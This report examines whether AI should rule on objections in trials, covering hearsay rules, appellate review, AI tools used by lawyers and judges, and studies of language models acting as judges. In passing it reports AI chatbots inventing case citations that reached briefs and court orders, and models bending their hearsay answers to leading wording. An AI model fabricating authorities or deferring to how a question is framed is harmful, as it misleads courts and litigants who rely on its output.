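# Should AI rule on courtroom objections, and who is accountable when it errs?

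## What a ruling on an objection is, and how an AI could come to make one

An objection is a party's formal protest during a trial that a question, an answer or an exhibit breaks the rules of evidence or procedure. The judge either sustains it, which keeps the material out, or overrules it, which lets the material in. A decision on whether the court may hear or see a piece of evidence is called an evidentiary ruling. American judges usually give these rulings aloud, within seconds, often while a jury listens.

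Software can now transcribe speech live and answer a legal question in about the time a judge takes to rule, so people have begun to ask whether it should rule on objections. They are drawn by the prospect of consistency and speed, but worry that much of the work is judgment and that someone has to answer for the mistakes. How serious these worries are depends on what a ruling involves and how the legal system handles a wrong one. Most of the law discussed below is US federal law, because objections matter most where a jury decides the facts and a judge controls what it hears.

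### One objection, from answer to ruling

In a hypothetical civil trial over a collision at a crossroads, the plaintiff's lawyer asks a witness about the traffic signal, and he answers, "My neighbour told me the light was red." The defendant's lawyer stands up and says, "Objection, hearsay."

Under Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), a party who wants to challenge the admission of evidence later must object in time and state the specific ground, unless the context makes the ground obvious. A bare "I object" may not be enough. *Objections*, Family Legal Care's guide for people in New York's family courts, tells readers to object as soon as they hear the question or the testimony.

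The judge now tests the remark against the definition of hearsay. Rule 801, in the text of the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker does not make while testifying at the current trial, and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, divides this into three steps, which are whether there is a statement, whether the speaker made it out of court, and whether the party offers it to prove that it is true. The neighbour asserted something in words, and he did so in the street, so the first two answers are yes. The third depends on why the lawyer is offering the remark. It is hearsay if the lawyer offers it to prove that the light was red, but not if the lawyer offers it only to explain why the witness telephoned the police, because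 that use does not require anyone to believe the neighbour. Judges therefore often ask counsel what they are offering a statement for.

Rule 802 bars hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it, and many rules do. If the neighbour is the defendant, his own words are not hearsay under Rule 801 when the plaintiff offers them against him. Otherwise the judge turns to the exceptions in Rule 803. One covers a description of an event given while the speaker is perceiving it or immediately afterwards. Another, the "excited utterance", covers a statement about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. A neighbour's shout of "He's gone through the red!" as the cars struck probably fits both exceptions, but a mention of it over the fence the following Sunday fits neither.

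The witness has not yet told the court which of these happened, so someone must ask him. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides the facts that determine admissibility and need not follow the rules of evidence in doing so, except those on privilege. Rule 103(d) requires the court to keep inadmissible material from the jury as far as practicable, so the judge may call the lawyers to the bench or send the jury out. In this example, the witness has already given the disputed answer, so if the judge sustains the objection, defence counsel will ask the judge to strike the answer from the record and instruct the jury to disregard it.

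The definition of hearsay also changes from time to time. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026. Under the amended rule, if a witness testifies and faces cross-examination, an earlier statement inconsistent with that testimony is not hearsay. Previously this held only for statements made under penalty of perjury, for instance at a hearing or in a deposition. So if the neighbour testifies that the light was green, the plaintiff could then use the remark over the fence as proof that it was red. Software trained on court opinions from 2025 would get this wrong until someone updated it, as would a judge who had missed the amendment.

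Lawyers call a provision a rule, in the narrow sense, when it fixes the result once the facts are known, and a standard when it leaves the decider to weigh them. Rule 403 is a standard, despite its name. It allows the judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time, among other things, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Suppose the plaintiff next offers a large colour photograph of himself lying injured in the road, and the defence objects under Rule 403. The judge has to consider how much the photograph adds if the surgeon is going to testify anyway, and whether it will tempt the jurors to punish the driver before they have worked out who had the green light. Two judges could rule opposite ways on the same photograph without either making an error.

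Berger (1992), in *When, If Ever, Does Evidentiary Error Constitute Reversible Error*, describes a case in which the trial judge went too far in exercising discretion. In a trial for conspiracy to commit robberies, the judge let the jury hear that one of the robbery victims had been raped, and the appeal court reversed. Berger also points out that most of the Federal Rules are standards, which leave room for discretion, while the hearsay exceptions are mostly rules in the narrow sense.

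Hearsay is therefore the easiest objection for an AI to rule on, though someone still has to infer why a statement is being offered and whether the speaker was excited. A developer can at least write test questions with agreed answers, as *LegalBench* did for the definition of hearsay but not for its exceptions. For Rule 403, it is hard to see what the answer key would be, other than a record of how judges have ruled.

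Where professional judges decide the facts themselves, as in much of continental Europe and in China, they tend to hear most of the evidence and weigh it in the judgment, so fewer objections need an immediate ruling. They still supervise the proceedings. In one recorded case in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), the human judge had the bailiff hand a statement back to the defendant to check before accepting it as evidence. The simulated judge did not apply this safeguard.

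### What becomes of a wrong ruling

Suppose the judge wrongly lets in the remark over the fence as an excited utterance. The trial goes on, but defence counsel objected in time, on the record, and named the ground. That preserves the error, so an appeal court will fully consider it. If the judge had wrongly kept the remark out, the plaintiff's lawyer would have had to preserve the error with an "offer of proof", telling the court what the evidence would have been. Once the judge has ruled definitively on the record, neither lawyer needs to repeat the objection or offer. If nobody objected, the appeal court may still correct a "plain error" that affects a substantial right, but it has no duty to.

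A litigant usually has to finish the trial and lose it before appealing a ruling on an objection. Under section 1291 of Title 28 of the US Code, federal appeal courts mainly hear appeals from final decisions, and a ruling on an objection is not one. There are exceptions, such as the right of federal prosecutors to appeal some pre-trial orders that exclude evidence. Some errors never reach an appeal court. If a judge wrongly excludes the prosecution's best evidence and the jury acquits, the prosecutor cannot appeal because of the bar on trying a person twice for the same offence.

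An appeal court that does reach the ruling reviews it deferentially, for "abuse of discretion". A ruling passes this test if it fell within the range of reasonable choices, even if the appeal judges would have ruled differently. *Appellate Review of Admissibility Decisions*, a treatise chapter, cites *General Electric v. Joiner*, in which the Supreme Court adopted this test for rulings on expert testimony, and adds that reversals are rare as a result. It traces the deference to the trial judge's familiarity with the details of the case and greater experience with evidence. Those reasons fit a person who was in the room. If software had ruled from a live transcript, appeal judges reading the same transcript would be about as well placed to rule, so the case for deferring to the software looks weak.

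Under the harmless error rule, a federal appeal court may reverse only if the error did harm, and it may then send the case back for whatever further proceedings are appropriate, as *Is Limited Remand Required If the District Court Admitted or Excluded Evidence* (2015) sets out. Harm means an effect on a party's "substantial rights", a phrase that Berger notes the rules do not define. In practice, appeal judges ask whether the ruling probably affected the result. If four other witnesses saw the red light, the neighbour's remark was harmless and the judgment stands. If the error breached a defendant's constitutional rights, prosecutors face a stricter test and must show that it was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

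*Harmless Errors* (2026) criticizes the way courts now apply this doctrine. Appeal judges ask whether the remaining evidence was strong enough to support the verdict anyway. The article argues that this method can hide mistaken eyewitness testimony, false confessions and unreliable forensic evidence, which appear repeatedly in cases that end in exoneration.

Appeal courts rarely reverse over an evidentiary ruling, though the best figures are old. Newman's *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (1992) covers all 2,025 decisions that his own court, the federal appeal court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, gave on district court judgments between July 1989 and June 1991. The court altered the judgment in 491 cases, but only nine of those because of an evidentiary ruling, six for wrongly admitting evidence and three for wrongly excluding it. Berger found thirty officially reported decisions across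 the whole federal system that reversed for evidentiary error in 1990, when federal courts were completing more than 20,000 trials a year. In twelve of the thirty, the trial judge had misapplied a fixed rule, a kind of error that software might plausibly catch. Another twelve involved a poor exercise of discretion.

State courts may be somewhat different. *State Criminal Appeals Revealed* (2017) examined 2,080 first appeals by convicted defendants, about a fifth of which raised an evidence claim other than a demand to suppress evidence. Of the defendants who raised such a claim, 20.8% got some favourable result, compared with 13.4% of the rest. But the study recorded how the whole appeal ended, so a different claim may have won it, and "favourable" included small changes to a sentence.

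None of these studies measures how often trial judges rule wrongly. A low reversal rate could mean that judges are nearly always right, or that appeals courts leave many mistakes standing because they defer to the trial judge or find the error harmless. Either way, the ruling in the courtroom is nearly always final for the litigant. Relying on appeals to catch an AI's errors would therefore mean relying on a check that seldom operates. Appeals also correct errors one case at a time, whereas a fault in software used across a court system would recur in every courtroom until someone noticed the pattern.

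### Four places for a machine

In this report, the developer is the company or body that builds an AI system (the "provider" in EU law). The deployer is the person or body that uses it, such as a judge, court system, arbitration body or law firm. Being accountable for an error can mean having a ruling reversed, paying damages or facing professional discipline, and these consequences do not all fall on the same person.

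| Role of the software | Who rules on the objection | Who could be answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting an advocate to object | The judge | The lawyer; the developer |
| Suggesting a ruling to the judge | The judge | The judge; the court system that supplied the tool; the developer |
| Ruling subject to challenge | The software, then a judge if a party asks | The court system; the judge who hears the challenge; a lawyer who fails to make one; the developer |
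| Ruling finally | The software | The court system; the developer |

Software that prompts lawyers to object is already on sale. NexLaw (2025), a vendor, advertises that a second lawyer at the table can use its product to monitor live testimony and feed objections to the lead counsel. Murray (2026) discusses an "agentic" assistant for advocates, software that carries out a chain of tasks by itself. These tools don't change the judge's job, but they change the lawyer's risk. If the tool misses an objection and the lawyer therefore never makes it, the error is not preserved, and the client may lose full review on appeal. Not every judge will allow such tools. One in Illinois barred lawyers from using AI in argument or during trial on 30 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*.

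Judges have AI tools too. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) quotes Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, who had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up. Displaying "hearsay, no exception, sustain" on a screen at the bench would be a small extension of this use.

An arrangement like that would have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's output before it takes effect. How well that person can check the output depends on how much time they have. *Judging AI* (2025), by a federal judge who tried a generative tool on the record of a trial over Texas election law, warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The judge ran the test only after publishing the court's own findings, and the first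 attempt, with a model from 2024, produced twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. Models have improved a great deal since then, but another problem may last longer. The tool applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs had argued for, and the judge suspected that it did so because they had filed more briefs. A judge could look into such a suspicion in an afternoon, but probably not in four seconds while a witness and jury wait.

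The parties might never learn that a judge had used AI to rule on an objection. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported that Los Angeles County's courts are testing Learned Hand, a tool that helps judges draft rulings, mainly on civil motions. No rule requires the judges to disclose that they used it, though state rules require them to consider doing so. A written ruling at least gives the parties reasons to examine, whereas the transcript may record only the word "sustained" for an objection. The judge remains responsible in the sense that an appeal court can reverse the ruling, but judicial immunity, the rule that nobody can sue judges for damages over their judicial acts, protects even a judge accused of relying wholly on AI, according to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026).

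When software rules subject to challenge, it sustains or overrules the objection and the trial moves on unless a lawyer asks the judge to review the ruling. The practical appeal is that judges would deal only with disputed rulings. But each ruling takes effect before anyone approves it, so there is not strictly a human in the loop. In a jury trial, if the software wrongly overrules an objection and the witness answers, the jury will have heard the answer by the time the judge steps in. To prevent this, lawyers would have to challenge the ruling before the witness answers, which amounts to objecting twice. They would also need to know whether staying silent after the software rules forfeits the point on appeal. Rule 103 excuses a party from repeating an objection once "the court rules definitively on the record", and nobody has had to decide whether a program's output would count.

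If an AI ruled finally, the decision would be fully delegated to it, and no person in the trial court could change the result, though an appeal after judgment might survive. No judge would have made a choice that anyone could examine, so a litigant who lost through a bad ruling could look only to the appeal court, with the reversal figures above, or to the court system and the developer. Thomson Reuters' *The judge's guide to AI adoption without compromising authority*, an account of a panel that Judge Heather Welch moderated, treats the human in the loop as the foundational principle for courts and proposes a "bright line" test for what they may delegate. Under that principle, neither form of machine ruling would be acceptable. Thomson Reuters sells software to lawyers and courts, so it has an interest in AI that assists judges.

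### What courts allow now

As of early December 2026, no court is known to let a machine rule on objections in a live trial. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, 2026) describes courts turning to AI to manage caseloads and automate legal tasks. *Beyond the Anecdotes*, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's report on how judges use generative AI, repeatedly notes that the tools can support judges but cannot replace their judgment. The systems that come closest to deciding anything handle written work outside the hearing, and News Arena India lists three. Estonia handles money claims of up to €7,000 through a semi-automated process that human clerks oversee. A court in Frankfurt has tested Frauke, a program that prepares draft text for judgments in air passenger cases, which judges assemble after reaching their decision. Taiwan has piloted a tool that drafts rulings in cases of drink-driving and aiding fraud.

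Machines preside over some mock trials. At a legal awards ceremony in Washington in 2026, a humanoid robot named Sophia heard a mock dispute about a football jersey licence and found for the player. *Humanoid Judge Tries Simulated Case* (2026), the Burton Awards' press release, described the show as a mix of law and humour. At least one public website offers mock hearings in which software rules instantly on objections for hearsay, relevance and leading questions.

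So a working program exists, although a reliable one may not, but a real court lacks the authority to use it. The American rulemakers' current AI proposal, a new Rule 707 that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed in May, covers machine output that a party offers as evidence and does not address how rulings are made. Rule 104(a) requires "the court" to decide whether evidence is admissible. Rule 101 defines several terms used in the rules, including "record" and "public office", but does not define "court".

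## AI used by advocates in live hearings: an Illinois order and a Georgia jury trial

Advocates, who raise the objections, have started using AI in hearings. One judge in Illinois and another in New York stopped it when they noticed, while a judge in Georgia requires only that the parties disclose it.

### The Illinois order

In November 2026, lawyer Tom Applewhite appeared before US District Judge Nancy Rosenstengel in East St. Louis, Illinois, representing Darren Huffman, who accused his former employer, United States Steel, of failing to accommodate his disability and retaliating against him. Almost every time the judge asked a question, Applewhite typed on his phone and then read from the screen, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* (2026). When she asked what he was doing, he admitted using AI. Some replies took 20 to 30 seconds, according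 to Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026), and he seems to have kept using it even after she told him to argue the case himself.

Applewhite's defence was that his system was closed off from the internet and drew on ten years of his own case records, and that he had worked the night before the hearing to make sure it produced accurate information. He told the judge he would be very limited without it. Afterwards he told Reuters that it made him a better lawyer and helped workers take on companies.

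Rosenstengel issued her order on 30 November. She objected that the lawyer had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" without taking time to verify the results, as quoted in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026). The Straits Times adds that she saw no sign of him pausing to consider whether the arguments served his client. She also wrote that chatbots hold no law licence and lack the human experience a lawyer's judgment requires, and that relying on them defeats the purpose of oral argument. She did not say that any of his answers were wrong, and she found no invented citations in his written submissions.

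The point about licences is the weakest of these, since a law book has no licence either and nobody minds a lawyer reading from a junior's notes. The point about verification is harder to rebut, because it would hold even if all the system's answers had been right. Applewhite had checked his system the night before, but that is different from checking its answer to a question he had only just heard.

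The judge called him capable and imposed no sanction. She decided the case for US Steel without a trial, on grounds she said were unrelated to the AI. She also added a footnote asking AI agents to remind anyone who seeks legal analysis during an argument or trial that courts generally disapprove.

### Whether the ban reaches objections

Her new courtroom rule, as The Straits Times quotes it, forbids lawyers and people representing themselves to use AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". The rule applies only in her courtroom, and it can be read in two ways. It may ban AI from trials altogether, including the live prompts that the vendor NexLaw advertises for a second lawyer at the table. Or it may ban AI only while someone is presenting an argument, whether at a hearing or at a trial. The second reading might allow a silent prompt, at least until the lead lawyer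 repeated it aloud, because naming the ground of an objection is itself a short argument. IBTimes UK summarizes the rule in the first sense and Davis in the second, so a cautious lawyer would not use the software in her courtroom at all.

Many objections in her court are raised before trial. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois' *Case Management Procedures* (2024), which set out her requirements before the AI ban, the parties disclose their exhibits at least 30 days before the month of trial and file written objections within 14 days. The judge resolves these at a pretrial conference when she can. The parties also exchange objections to recorded testimony a week before that conference. A lawyer could draft all of this with AI and still have days to check it. Using AI to prepare has attracted much less criticism than Applewhite's phone did. Mark Lanier, a trial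 lawyer who won a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, used AI to prepare and called it "a total game changer", according to *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial* (Herrera, 2026).

The objections that remain for trial are mostly to questions or answers that nobody foresaw. Software's speed would be most useful for these, but the lawyer would also have the least time to check its output. A 20-second delay is awkward in a legal argument, but it makes a prompt to object useless, because the witness will have answered. NexLaw's description of its product is a sales claim, and a buyer would want to know how soon after a question the prompt appears and how many valid objections the software misses.

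Even when a prompt is instant and correct, the lawyer still has to decide whether to object. Trial lawyers let many improper questions go by, because the answer will do no harm or because objecting would make the jury curious about it. Rosenstengel's worry about whether an argument serves the client applies here too. But a one-word prompt is much easier to check than a paragraph of legal argument. A trained lawyer who sees "hearsay" on a screen can often tell at once whether it is right, as people recognize a name they could not have recalled. So a lawyer who takes such prompts may be exercising more judgment than Applewhite was, although a broad reading of the rule would forbid both practices.

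### Litigants without a lawyer

Daniel Jensen distributes products containing THC, the intoxicating compound in cannabis. In June 2024 he sued Ian Aros-Ponton, a retailer. He alleges that they verbally agreed to a 50/50 partnership in which Jensen would supply a new store and Aros-Ponton would run it, and that Aros-Ponton then shut him out. Jensen represents himself with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and his case reached a jury in the Georgia State-wide Business Court.

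The September before the trial, Judge William Grady Hamrick found "13 inaccurate or misleading citations" in Jensen's briefs, according to the ABA Journal's *Pro se litigant starts trial with help of artificial intelligence*. ("Pro se" means without a lawyer.) The judge ordered the parties to disclose any further use of AI, and Jensen's filings have since come with forms that name the two chatbots. The article also cites University of Miami research that found courts dismissed 61% of federal complaints filed with AI, compared with 54% of those filed without it. People with weaker claims may be more inclined to use AI, so the gap does not show that AI made the complaints worse.

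Jensen gave his own opening statement. During witness testimony he had to ask how to show evidence, and he had trouble organizing copies of his exhibits for the judge and the opposing lawyer. The ABA Journal's account covers the start of the trial, so it gives no verdict, and it mentions no objections.

Claims like his tend to draw objections, though. If Jensen testified, "He told me we'd be fifty-fifty," the defence could object that this is hearsay, and there would be two good replies. Words that form an agreement have legal effect because someone spoke them, so Jensen would not be offering them to prove that they were true. They are also the opposing party's own words, and Georgia's evidence code, like the federal rules, lets him use those against that party. A chatbot could probably supply both replies, but Jensen would have to realize that the judge was waiting for one and give it from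 the witness stand, presumably without his phone. He also had practical difficulties on the first day, and software can explain how to introduce an exhibit but cannot hand out the copies.

Jerome Dewald went further and tried to have an AI avatar argue for him. On 26 March 2025 he was due to argue his own appeal in an employment dispute before five judges in New York, and he had asked the court for permission to play a prerecorded video. The Independent's *An AI avatar tried to argue a case* describes a smiling, youthful man in a sweater appearing on the screen. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels interrupted within seconds to ask whether the man was counsel. "I generated that. That's not a real person," Dewald answered. She had the video shut off and told him that she did not appreciate being misled. Above the Law's *Appellant Sends AI Avatar to Oral Argument* (2025) reports that she also accused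 him of using the courtroom to launch a business, then gave him five minutes to argue in person. Dewald, who had hoped the avatar would spare the court his usual mumbling, later apologized.

The judge was angry mainly because Dewald had not told the court, so the episode is weak evidence of how she would have treated a disclosed avatar. It has even less bearing on objections, because an appeal hearing has no witnesses and a recording cannot respond to testimony as it is given.

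Rosenstengel's ban covers lawyers as well as people like Jensen and Dewald, but it would hurt lawyers less, because they still have a legal education without their phones. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom defends the rule that only lawyers may practise law as a protection against bad legal services, but says that it also limits access to legal help, and that people without lawyers often face institutions such as banks. Above the Law, by contrast, argues that people without lawyers do better speaking for themselves than using AI in the courtroom, because judges can then ask them questions and will probably bring out the case more effectively. That is plausible for an appeal, but in a jury trial the judge has to stay neutral and cannot keep telling one side when to object. People without lawyers would therefore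 gain the most from a prompt, but are the least likely to get one from anyone else in the room.

### Who answers for the advocate's mistake

A lawyer who objects on an AI tool's advice is fully responsible for the objection. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, require competence, candour towards the court and supervision of assistants. They also forbid lawyers to raise an issue without a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. According to the ABA Journal, a panellist at the association's technology show told lawyers that candour and competence require them to verify all information they submit to a court, and to admit it immediately if an invented case gets through.

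Judges have punished lawyers for failing to check AI output. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, which cost the lawyers $5,000. Ehrlich (2025), in *AI in the courts*, had expected it to serve as a warning, but the penalties have since climbed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles imposed $31,100 in fines and damages on two law firms over one petition. A lawyer can be liable without having used the software. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* includes a Hawaii lawyer who was fined $100 because a brief drafted by a hired attorney cited an invented case. By the same logic, a lead lawyer could not escape blame by saying that a colleague was watching the screen.

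All of these penalties concern written documents, which someone had time to read. So do many of the new rules. DeKalb County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, covers only briefs, proposed orders and other written submissions, whether from lawyers or self-represented people. A bad spoken objection usually does little harm, because the judge overrules it and the trial goes on. Judges would probably punish it only if it were part of a pattern.

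A missed objection can be far more serious. The client bears the loss first, because an appeal court may then correct only a plain error. The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but will normally have to prove that the objection would have succeeded and that the case would then have ended better. Courts also allow lawyers a good deal of freedom in tactics, and staying silent often looks like a tactical choice. A convicted defendant may claim ineffective assistance of counsel, but must show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that there is a reasonable probability the result would otherwise have been different. In either case, a lawyer who explained that the software had shown no prompt would be admitting they relied on it.

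People without a lawyer have none of these remedies. They have nobody to sue for malpractice, except perhaps the developer, and a defendant who chooses to represent himself cannot later complain about the quality of his own defense. Judges also hold self-represented litigants accountable for AI errors. In *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026), a plaintiff admitted that his part of a joint report contained inaccuracies because he had relied on generative AI. The court admonished him and issued an order on disclosure and certification.

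### When the advocate's tool and the judge's tool come from one company

An objection has no effect unless the judge sustains it, so software that prompts advocates can favour one side and suggest objections that will probably fail. If a crash victim's neighbour is about to repeat what he shouted as the cars collided, the defendant's software should suggest a hearsay objection even though the excited utterance exception probably applies, because the defendant loses little by trying. The plaintiff's software should suggest the exception. Neither program has to weigh the two positions, and a tool tuned to help one side would be badly suited to doing so. A tool that ruled on objections would have to consider both sides' arguments and treat wrongly excluding evidence as seriously as wrongly admitting it.

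This division of labour works only if the judge checks what the advocates put forward, and in two Georgia cases that check failed with AI-generated text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office* (2026) quotes one of them, *Payne v. State*, at length. Prosecutor Deborah Leslie cited nonexistent cases in a brief opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison for murder. Leslie then wrote most of the trial court's order refusing the new trial, and that order also contained fake citations. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it, admonished her office, vacated the order and sent the matter back for a new one. It also urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully.

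Within weeks, the state's Court of Appeals vacated part of another ruling, in a discrimination dispute involving Henry County's schools. The trial judge had signed an order drafted by the plaintiffs' attorney that relied on at least one case invented by AI. The appeals judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. Both trial judges missed such errors in written orders they had time to check.

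A judge could also use a tool from the company that supplies the lawyers. No such arrangement has come to light in a live trial, but it would be natural for a company that already sells to both lawyers and courts. The judge's tool would tend to make the same suggestions as the advocate's because both use the same model, and she might mistake this for independent confirmation. For example, if the company had not yet updated its model for the amendment to Rule 801 that took effect on 1 December 2026, the defence lawyer's tool would suggest objecting to a witness's earlier inconsistent statement, the plaintiff's tool would offer no reply, and the judge's tool would suggest sustaining the objection, all based on the old law. If the model instead overlooked a valid objection, the error would be harder to notice because nobody would raise the objection. Buying from different companies would help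 only if their products used different underlying models.

A shared supplier would also raise problems of fairness. A lawyer who subscribed to the same product as the judge could test wordings the night before and learn which ones led it to suggest "sustained", while an opponent who could not afford it would have to guess. The company might also hold one side's confidential files, like the decade of records in Applewhite's system, while advising the judge on that side's case. Rosenstengel's procedures already prohibit lawyers from speaking to the court about the substance of a pending case without the other side present. A company supplying both the judge and a lawyer would have to show that no information passed between its two products, and the parties could not easily check.

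## Experiments that put language models in the place of judges and jurors

A judge considering such a tool would first want to know how often its answers are right. Researchers have mostly studied how language models behave when they do the whole job of a judge or juror, giving them appeals, sentencing decisions and entire mock trials. No published study seems to have had a model rule on a series of objections while witnesses testified, so the evidence on objections comes from a set of hearsay questions and from details of experiments designed to test other things.

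### A judge that follows the rules

Two of the main studies come from the University of Chicago Law School. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the decision under appeal followed precedent. A judge who cared only about the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

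GPT-4o followed precedent rather than being swayed by the defendant's character, as law students had in the earlier experiment. The federal judges had done roughly the opposite, with the defendant's character swaying them and precedent influencing them less. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, about eight for each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The University of Chicago's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026 describes the judges as influenced "at the margins".

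Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post about the study, they describe asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts but set them aside as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules strictly without considering things such as fairness or sympathy.

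Their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested newer models on a case about a car accident. A passenger was hurt in either Kansas or Nebraska while a friend was driving, and a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide which of those two states' law governed the claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experimenters varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. A typical rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened, while a typical standard selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

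GPT-5 followed the governing law in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but other models scored as low as 50%.

Since there were only two states to choose from, 52% is about what chance would produce. I would not apply this startling figure to objections, because federal judges seldom decide choice-of-law problems without briefs and a law clerk's memo, but they rule on hearsay unaided and very often. The paper also counts every departure from the legally expected answer as an error, though it acknowledges that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion the standard grants.

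That concession leads the authors to a more interesting claim, that the departures may be a strength. Law students are formalists too, and hardly anyone thinks they would make better judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in the lecture. On this view, experience teaches judges, among other things, when applying a rule strictly will produce a bad result. Anthropic's Claude drafted the blog post from the paper, and suggested that a strict rule-follower could be valuable where emotion might cloud human judgment. The authors added in brackets that they were "skeptical that there are many such cases".

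The obvious reply is that a judge who bends the law for a likeable defendant is withholding the same favour from an unlikeable one. Posner and Saran do not claim to have settled this, and write that whether the model was the better or the worse judge may depend on old questions in legal philosophy more than on progress in AI. (Whether greater accuracy would entitle a machine to the job is a further dispute.)

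For objections, the answer seems to depend on the kind of provision the judge is applying. Suppose the trial judge lets in the neighbour's remark over the fence because the plaintiff is badly hurt and has little other evidence. Few lawyers would call that wise, since the remark fits none of the hearsay exceptions. But under Rule 403, the judge has to estimate how jurors will react to the photograph of the injured plaintiff, so understanding people is part of applying the law correctly, and the rule gives a formalist little to follow.

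Posner also pointed out that AI learns from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to what actually moved the judges. For objections, even that reasoning is limited, because most of it comes from appeal courts, which defer to the trial judge. A model trained on those opinions probably learns which rulings appeal courts tolerate, a looser standard than whether the rulings are right.

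### Ninety-four questions about hearsay

The hearsay task in *LegalBench*, a 2023 collection of legal reasoning tests, comes closest to testing evidentiary rulings. Each of its 94 test questions describes a piece of evidence, and the model must decide whether it meets the definition of hearsay. The 2023 scores are out of date, but Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested eleven models on the same questions in December 2025.

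Results are F1 scores, which combine how much of the real hearsay the model caught with how often it was right when it called something hearsay. A perfect score is 100. When the models saw a few worked examples and then answered directly, they averaged 73.2, with scores ranging from 47.2 for GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to 84.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, scored 81.8.

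GPT-5.2's F1 score of 81.8 can be converted into a count of mistakes. Of the 94 items, 41 are hearsay. If the score treats "hearsay" as the positive answer, as is usual, 81.8 can only mean that the model caught 36 hearsay items, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 11 items that were not hearsay. That is 16 mistakes in 94, or 17%. The best hearsay score with any prompting method tested was 89.7, also from GPT-5.2, which works out to eight or nine mistakes.

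In one of those methods, the model answered small questions, such as whether someone made the statement outside court and whether it is offered to prove what it asserts, and a conventional program then applied the definition of hearsay to the answers. This should have helped a lot if the models understood the scenarios but made mistakes in the logic. On the study's other two subjects, scientific texts and eligibility for clinical trials, the program improved on letting the model combine its own answers by 8.5 and nearly 20 points. On hearsay the gain was 0.7 points. Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that the difficulty with hearsay lies in interpreting the language, which better logic afterwards cannot fix.

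The method could also help anyone who has to correct a wrong ruling, because it records each small answer. A reviewer could see, for instance, that the software had classed the neighbour's words as testimony given in court.

In some ways the quiz is easier than a trial. A typical question begins "To prove that Tom was in town" and then describes the evidence, so it supplies the lawyer's purpose in offering the statement. The quiz also leaves out the hearsay exceptions. The questions have been public since 2023, so some models may have had them in their training data. However, the models of December 2025 are far behind those of December 2026, and I expect the current ones to do much better. Nobody seems to have published their hearsay scores.

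*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) used the same 94 scenarios to test whether a model's answer depends on how the question is worded, which matters a great deal in court. The study used 5,638 yes-or-no versions of the hearsay questions, about 60 per scenario, that changed the wording but not the evidence. For example, "Is this hearsay?" became "This is not hearsay, correct?", sometimes with a leading reason attached. Nine open models answered these along with similar questions on other legal issues, finance and medicine.

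On average, the models answered between 52% and 61% of individual questions correctly. But no model answered every version of the question correctly for any of the 594 scenarios, and most leaned towards saying yes. In a courtroom, nobody puts the question neutrally. One lawyer says "Objection, hearsay" and the other says "It's not offered for its truth, Your Honour", and both are leading questions in the sense that Kim and colleagues tested. However, their results pool hearsay with other subjects, and the models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first. A strong model that reasons may resist leading questions much better, but they leave testing that for future work.

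### Mock trials with machines in the cast

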